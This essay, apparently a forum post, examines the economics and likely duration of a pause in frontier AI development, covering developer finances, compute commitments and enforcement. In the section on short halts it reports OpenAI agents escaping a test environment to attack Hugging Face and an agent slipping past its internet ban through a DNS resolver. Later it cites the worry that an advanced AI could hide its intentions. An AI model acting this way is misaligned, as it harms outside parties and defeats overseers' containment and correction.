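Anthropic's valuation depends on its revenue growing several-fold by 2030. It raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, which the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated would require gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic seems to have the margin already, but Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so it would still have to grow four- to sixfold. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's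 S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the listing could value the company at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which would require even more growth. Wider use of existing models could provide some of that growth, but revenue growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while new models were still being released.

A fall in the share price hurts shareholders first. It affects the company if it needs to sell new shares or pays its staff in them. OpenAI awarded employees about $6 billion of stock in 2025, roughly four times their salaries and benefits on Sevilla and colleagues' figures. If the stock lost half its value, many engineers would leave or want more cash, and the extra pay would offset some of the savings from not training new models.

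### Computing power that developers have already ordered

During a pause, Anthropic couldn't simply stop paying for the chips it no longer needed for training. According to Sacra, its purchase commitments and leases come to $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031. Its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in a filing that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

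These figures give a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could last if a pause had begun on 1 October. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. Excluding computing, stock awards and donations, its costs were running at about $18 billion a year. The table assumes that Anthropic pays every commitment, in equal instalments after the first year, and buys no other computing power. The right-hand column adds the $100 billion that Tully expects the share sale to raise.

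| Revenue during the pause | Money runs out | With $100 billion from the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at once to $40 billion a year | Autumn 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Stays at $80 billion a year | Spring 2030 | Not before 2031 |
| Starts at $80 billion and grows 20 percent a year | Not before 2031 | Not before 2031 |

Anthropic could therefore get through a pause of one or two years even if its revenue halved. For a longer pause, it would need growth, new funding or easier terms from its suppliers. Easier terms are possible, since Tully found that 70 percent of an earlier total of $630 billion in commitments was non-cancellable, which leaves some room to cut. Suppliers may also accept smaller payments rather than see a customer go bankrupt.

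The top row could result from a price war or from Anthropic pausing alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's central plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals without such self-improvement. A coordinated pause would remove that threat.

OpenAI started from a weaker position. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026. Google is in a safer position than either company because it can fund its models from advertising and other businesses.

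### Who else is counting on growth

Other companies expect income from the spending commitments that AI developers have made. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, and Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic also has contracts with Nscale and Lambda, smaller companies that can't absorb a default as easily as Amazon can.

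In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. If a pause halved the smaller amount, builders and chipmakers would lose $350 billion of orders a year, slightly more than 1 percent of American GDP, though much of that money goes to factories in Asia.

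The cloud companies once paid for this construction out of current earnings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt. Its Financial Policy Committee had warned in October that shares in AI-focused companies looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp fall in the market had grown.

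How badly a pause would hurt lenders depends on how much of this computing power was meant for training. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that inference used about 40 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in early 2026 ($2.4 billion of $8.9 billion). If the same shares hold for the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes over the year, $19 billion to $28 billion would pay for serving customers and the other $42 billion to $51 billion mostly for research. Anthropic's customers would then have to use between two and a half and almost four times as much computing power as planned to keep all of those chips in use during a pause.

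That is a lot, but demand already exceeds supply, according to Axios, and lower prices would increase demand. The industry is also less dependent on frontier training than its leading developers are. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If frontier developers use at most half of the world's AI compute and devote 60 to 73 percent of that to research, no more than about 37 percent of all AI compute goes into developing frontier models. Other uses, such as smaller models, advertising systems and customers who rent chips, could continue.

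Planned data centres are much more exposed to a pause than existing ones. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A lender who financed a data centre due to open in 2029 was counting on similar growth, and demand for existing models might not fill it until years after it opens, if ever.

### Leicht's argument about what comes after a collapse

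In his essay *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that even people who care mainly about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development has gone fairly well so far, partly by luck. Besides the small overhang, he points to competition among several developers and democracies' control of the supply of advanced chips. He thinks a pause could replace these favorable conditions with worse ones.

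A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that a pause is meant to give people time to improve the current situation, not to replace it with a new one. Leicht's reply rests on his doubt that AI companies and their financing would survive a pause, even if the data centres kept running. In his view, developers would take a heavy loss and put some of their computing power to other uses, but people would still know that advanced AI is possible and want the revenue or strategic power. Some would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ways designed to avoid detection by those enforcing the pause. That work could depend much less on an international chip supply and might start inside governments, so today's favourable conditions would be gone.

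Bankruptcy changes who owns a data centre but does not stop it from working. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. To repay the $38 billion over five years, without interest, the owner needs about $8.5 billion a year from customers. If customers pay only $3 billion a year, the owner defaults. But a buyer who gets the site for $5 billion makes $2.1 billion a year after operating costs by keeping it open, and a hospital using a model there might notice no change except in who bills it.

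Something similar happened to Iridium, a satellite-phone company that went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion on its network. New owners bought the network for $25 million and kept it running. Motorola had been preparing to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere until a Pentagon contract made the rescue possible. A government that imposed a pause could avoid depending on luck by arranging in advance for someone to take over a failed developer's model parameters and service contracts.

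Servers wear out, however, and they make up 60 percent of the cost of owning such a data centre. In a pause of several years, new owners would have to replace them with revenue from customers. That should be possible with margins like Anthropic's, but much harder if competition pushes prices down towards running costs.

This answer deals with the supply of existing models and mostly doesn't resolve Leicht's worry about secret projects. A collapse in funding would make those projects harder to pay for, but it would also help them by putting experienced researchers out of work and filling the market with cheap second-hand chips. Inspectors would have to follow every chip through the bankruptcy sales. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest against a sudden, badly enforced pause and much weaker against one in which inspectors track chips from the start and lenders have time to adjust. He would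 reply that politicians are far more likely to deliver a sudden, badly enforced one.

### Firms that wait for a better model

Expected progress affects buyers as well as investors. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that firms can have good reason to delay buying a new technology that is improving quickly, because next year's version may make today's purchase obsolete. Rapid progress can therefore slow adoption.

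Suppose an insurer can spend $1 million to build a claims system around an existing model, which would save it $600,000 a year. A better model would save $900,000 a year but would need a new system, which would also cost $1 million. The insurer looks five years ahead and ignores interest.

| The insurer's choice | Gain if the better model arrives after one year | Gain if a pause delays it to two years |
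|---|---|---|
| Build now and keep the system | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Build now and rebuild for the better model | $2.2 million | $1.9 million |
| Wait and build once | $2.6 million | $1.7 million |

The pause leads the insurer to build now instead of waiting for the better model. It adopts AI a year sooner but ends up $600,000 worse off than if the better model had come on time, because earlier adoption offsets only part of the loss from the delay.

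Building at once can benefit the insurer if it was too optimistic about the better model. If that model had turned out to save only $650,000 a year, waiting for it would have brought $1.6 million, less than the $2 million from building at once. Other firms might also learn from an early system and copy it, which the insurer leaves out of its calculation.

Waiting also makes sense only if switching to a new model would mean repeating much of the work. If the insurer could switch with a drop-in upgrade for $100,000 instead of $1 million, it would gain $3.1 million by building now and switching later, so it would start at once even without a pause. A pause therefore speeds up adoption most in firms that are already slow to benefit from new models.

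Anthropic's customers behave partly as Rosenberg would predict, in that they use AI but avoid tying themselves to one version of it. The $13.8 billion they have contracted to spend equals about two months of revenue at October's rate. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. A pause would give customers less reason to avoid long contracts, and longer contracts would give developers the steadier income their lenders want. Anthropic already offers lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

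The same short commitments could equally come from doubts about whether AI is worth the money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies shocked by their AI bills and cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40 percent of nearly 1,000 firms reported savings of less than 10 percent. If a firm is holding back because of cost, a pause would not make it start sooner unless prices fell.

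### Projects that depend on a better model

Other firms start building before any model is good enough, so that the product is ready when one arrives. Freelance work shows how this can succeed. In October 2025, agents failed nearly all of the Remote Labor Index projects, so a company that began building an automated design service that month would have depended entirely on future models. Thirteen months later, the best model could do about two fifths of the projects. If a pause had started in October 2025, the company would probably have failed.

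In an invented example, a start-up needs $5 million to build an AI bookkeeper. The founders see a 60 percent chance that next year's models will make the product work, which would make it worth $12 million. The expected value is $7.2 million, so the project is worth starting. During a pause, post-training might still offer a 20 percent chance, but the expected value would fall to $2.4 million and nobody would fund the project from the beginning. If the founders had already spent $4 million, though, they should finish, because the remaining $1 million still buys an expected $2.4 million. A pause would stop new projects of this kind more reliably than partly built ones.

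Some of the people and money freed this way could go to firms that can already use existing models. For example, an engineer who is no longer building an AI bookkeeper could connect an insurer's claims records to an existing model. Society would then get more from existing models, but the shift would take time, and the products that needed a better model would remain unbuilt.

A pause announced for only a few months would change few of these decisions. Firms that were waiting for better models would mostly keep waiting, and start-ups with enough cash would wait for the pause to end. Firms would adopt existing models sooner only if governments convinced them that better models were years away, and that belief would also do the most damage to share prices and to lending for data centres.

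## How long a pause could last

Investors and firms would respond to how long they expected a pause to last. Nobody has yet tried a pause lasting years, but in 2026 developers and the US government held back frontier models several times, for weeks each time. Because most rivals kept working, these delays are a better guide to a short halt by one company than to anything longer.

### Weeks

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that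 the Commerce Department then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July.

For about twenty days, customers had to use other models. Few firms can have rebuilt much of their work around Fable 5 in three days, so they had little to undo. Withdrawing a model after a year would do far more harm, because hospitals and insurers might depend on it by then. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the government restricted OpenAI's models too, so OpenAI had less of an opportunity than it might have hoped for. The episode did not put investors off for long. In November they bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record.

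OpenAI's halts interrupted research but took no product away from customers. On 20 July the company discovered that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, another AI company. It disabled an unreleased prototype that had taken part and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller ones continued, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI also put more money into AI systems that watch the agents it is testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

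About a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, an agent got around them. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it reached a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models and running them internally, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). It resumed both after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

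In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Because OpenAI was releasing models in quick succession, customers waited only a few weeks for a replacement, but during a pause there would be no replacement.

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, differs from OpenAI's halts because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It has also suspended general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but customers keep the models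 they already have. Lotz reports that on the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal is for the whole industry and isn't a delay like Anthropic's.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, adding about $190 billion to its market value. Jeong (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* ("Anthropic jumps 16% despite slowing AI development"), suggests that the safety measures may have raised trust in the company, but also that buyers saw a bargain after the shares had fallen below their offer price. Other technology shares rose too, including Alphabet's by 7.4 percent. The jump therefore doesn't prove that investors like delays, but it suggests that six weeks is too short to frighten them. In the earlier valuation example, even a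 one-year pause by every developer reduced a company's value by only about 5 percent.

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers keep working in the meantime, and a training run that starts in January can use what they learned in December. They are also working faster. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

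Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait recurs with each new model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the automation of AI research, would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

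Safety advocates wanted far more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as once Anthropic's closest allies. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Competition is the first limit on a delay of weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers would barely notice such a short delay. If the potential value of new models grows by 30 percent a year, as in the earlier cost example, six weeks without progress would leave the best model about 3 percent less valuable than it would have been.

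### Six months to two years

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months. Many organisations would need longer than that just to connect a model to their records and train their staff, so if every developer had paused for six months, few customers would have run out of ways to use existing models.

Amodei wants more time than the letter called for, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, and he hopes to gain it through pacing. His most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days, far short of a year. By their figures, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days long, but by only 2.1 days when it is 60. Even if the rate stayed at 2.1 for longer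 waits, companies would have to keep every new model out of capabilities research for 174 days to gain one year, almost twice the 90-day maximum in Amodei's opening range. These estimates come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for his current proposals to gain the time he wants.

People would keep getting more out of AI throughout a full stop of one or two years, because existing models have value that is not yet deployed. In the earlier cost example, the benefit from existing models doubles in two years as adoption spreads. But in the second year of the stop, people would lose anywhere from none to two fifths of the benefit they could have had without it, depending on how much of the value of better models comes through drop-in upgrades.

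Other pressures would probably end the pause before people had exhausted the existing models. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers might draw level within six months to a year. If everybody stopped, these pressures would take longer to build. If training became ten times more efficient each year, runs under MIRI's limit would match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after about two years. A developer like Anthropic would run out of cash soon after that if its revenue had halved. Governments could lower the limit and help renegotiate debts, but they would have to start well before the two years were up.

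Lifland would have the United States pause immediately to show that it was serious, then use the time before China catches up to bargain. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, American developers would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Such a pause would last either a few months or many years. Existing models could easily meet users' needs during a few months of talks. The American negotiators would have a harder time, because their country's lead would shrink every month.

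How long a pause needs to last depends on how fast researchers can learn to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and doubts that anybody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. Amodei expects much more progress from a year or two. His view best supports the case that society would lose little by pausing, although he opposes a pause. If he is right, existing models could fill most of the gap, and the remaining losses would be bearable. If Lifland is right, people would have to rely on existing models for much longer, and the harvest argument would get weaker with each additional year.

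### A decade or more

In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People in the scenario keep getting better models until the mid-2030s, and the world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the decade even though the governments also limit robot production, according to a footnote that a reader of *AI 2040* quotes. A slowdown in which most people get richer every year would be much easier for politicians to defend than a freeze. MIRI's treaty is closer to a freeze, and it might have to stay in force for decades.

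Under a freeze of that length, firms might get most of the value out of existing models long before the end. Nardo guessed that an economy takes five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of GPT-3.5. If adapting to today's models takes about as long, firms would reach that point by the mid-2030s. After that, the yearly benefit from existing models would rise only through post-training, better scaffolds and cheaper inference, while the benefit that new models could have brought kept growing. Adoption could take longer, as it did with electric power in factories.

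Governments would also have to control much more than training. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), explains why most clearly. He infers from an estimate of the human brain's computation that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also MIRI's legal maximum. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945.

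The table below uses two and a half years. Its right-hand column adds an international ban that makes hardware 1,000 percent more expensive, an example Barnett also uses.

| Years into the pause | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $11,000,000 |
| 10 | $62,500 | $690,000 |
| 20 | $3,900 | $43,000 |
| 30 | $240 | $2,700 |

The ban's effect lasts less than nine years, because halving the price three and a half times cancels an elevenfold rise. Barnett assumes that chips keep improving despite the ban. MIRI would restrict chip research and manufacturing to prevent that, and the restrictions could work for quite a while, since very few companies can make advanced chips.

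Algorithmic progress looks harder to contain. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, and he thinks most such progress comes from small experiments and openly shared ideas. To stop it, every government would have to police what people ordinarily consider free speech and monitor how people use existing models, because those models can help with the research.

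Barnett compares sustaining a pause to eliminating tax havens. Governments have tried repeatedly to eliminate them, but low taxes attract so much money that some countries always offer them. A country that built advanced AI during a worldwide pause could gain far more. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He quotes a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that computers monitor around the clock.

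One commenter disagreed with the essay's ending, expecting people and governments to drop the pause rather than accept totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. This suggests that oppressive governments are common, but it is weak evidence that free countries would become oppressive to maintain a pause. The pause seems more likely to collapse, so enforcement limits how long it can last.

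A reader of *AI 2040* suggested that governments worried enough about the danger to make a deal with China would be unlikely to leave the technology with private companies. American law already gives the US government ways to take those companies over. After a takeover, hospitals and insurers would get existing models from the state. The pressure from investors would end, though shareholders would fight the takeover, and users would have to trust the government with whatever they typed.

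The proposals differ in who has to stop as much as in how long they last.

| Proposal | Length | Who stops or slows down | What probably limits it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic, for pretraining only | Other American developers |
| The 2023 letter | At least six months | All AI labs | Chinese developers, if they don't join |
| Amodei's pacing | An extra year or two | American developers, with some coordination with China | Chinese developers, unless export controls hold them back |
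| Plan A | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 | American and Chinese developers, under a shared ceiling | Trust between the two governments |
| MIRI's treaty | Possibly decades | Everyone | Cheaper computing and better algorithms |

### Whether a pause would stay in force

Moratoriums on other technologies have tended either to end quickly or to become permanent, according to Matthew Barnett. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed the next year, after agreeing on safety rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

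A ban is easier to keep when people have a substitute. Germans could do without reactors because other power stations supplied their electricity, and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere let governments keep testing underground. Existing models would be the substitute during a pause. The better they serve people, the fewer people will press for new ones, and the more likely a pause intended to last two years is to last twenty. MIRI might welcome a longer pause, but anyone who had accepted one because it would be short and sacrifice little would have reason to worry.

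Barnett thinks governments would extend a temporary pause by default because nobody could show that it was safe to end it. An advanced AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so he doubts that companies could prove their systems safe within decades. Lifting the pause would also become more frightening the longer it lasted, because the overhang would keep growing.

One commenter objected that governments could permit particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, much as they banned nuclear tests but allowed laboratory work. Barnett answered that such rules would not be a moratorium in the usual sense. They would still let a pause end in stages.

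OpenAI's halts show why a narrow condition for restarting is useful but risky. In September the company promised to resume training once it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had run more simulated attacks on the system. Engineers can meet a condition like that in weeks. But OpenAI had improved its controls after the July attack, and an agent escaped anyway. A government would want outsiders to check the fix before letting training resume.

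A pause can also collapse, as one on nuclear testing did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Both signed the 1963 treaty only after they had resumed testing.

With AI, the pressure to restart would come largely from money. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues that a pause would be much harder to achieve if people waited until AI could do most jobs as well as skilled workers. Such AI would be so valuable that the industry would lobby fiercely against stopping. It could also speed up research on capabilities, perhaps more than research on safety, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage with a good model could do the work of a team of PhDs, inspectors would have trouble finding secret projects.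 Dickens also doubts that developers would judge the risk honestly, since stopping would certainly destroy their profits, while continuing only might lead to disaster.

Each step towards human-level AI gives people a better substitute for new models, but also a stronger reason to want the next one. Which effect matters more may depend on whether people can see what they are missing. If one country paused alone, its firms would watch foreign competitors adopt better models and would complain within months. In a worldwide pause, no better model would be on sale anywhere, so most customers would have nothing to compare theirs with. Developers would still have a good idea of how much they could earn from the next model, and some might have one finished and unreleased.

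Dickens says public opinion could make a later pause easier, because people already dislike AI and would dislike it far more if it took their jobs. The high unemployment among office workers in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario somewhat supports this. But voters angry about jobs might ask for restrictions on the AI that is already replacing them, and a pause on training would leave all of it running.

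In a comment on Dickens's post, Guthmann asked how a stock-market listing would affect the difficulty of pausing. Anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic since 19 November. Pension funds and small savers who hold them would lose money in a long pause, and politicians listen to these shareholders more readily than to a few venture capitalists. The rise in the share price on 30 November does little to ease this concern, because a six-week delay barely affects the profits that shareholders expect in the 2030s.

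Some people fear that developers could not restart frontier training after a pause, even if governments let them. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, attributes AI's fast progress to growing investment on top of steadily improving chips. If a pause broke the momentum, investors might not come back, and progress would slow to the pace of better hardware alone. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence a worse fate than a moderate risk of extinction. The worry is reasonable for a pause of several years, since lenders would have written off data centres and engineers would have moved to other work. It is much less convincing for a six-month pause, because existing models would still earn money and investors could judge from their sales what the next ones might be worth.

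For now, the American government does not want to slow down. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei says the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would fall far short of inspections, though inspectors would need something like it. Lotz expects power in Washington to shift soon, as calls for new restrictions grow.

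The United States could also lengthen a unilateral slowdown by holding China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to do this and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If tighter chip controls extended the American lead from six months to a year, American developers could stop for about twice as long before Chinese developers caught up. But the same controls would make China less willing to sign an agreement, and a pause is unlikely to last many years without one.

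Preparation would help a pause last under any government. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the staff petition mentioned earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. With working inspections, a government could maintain a pause until researchers had produced useful results, instead of having to guess when its rivals had resumed training.
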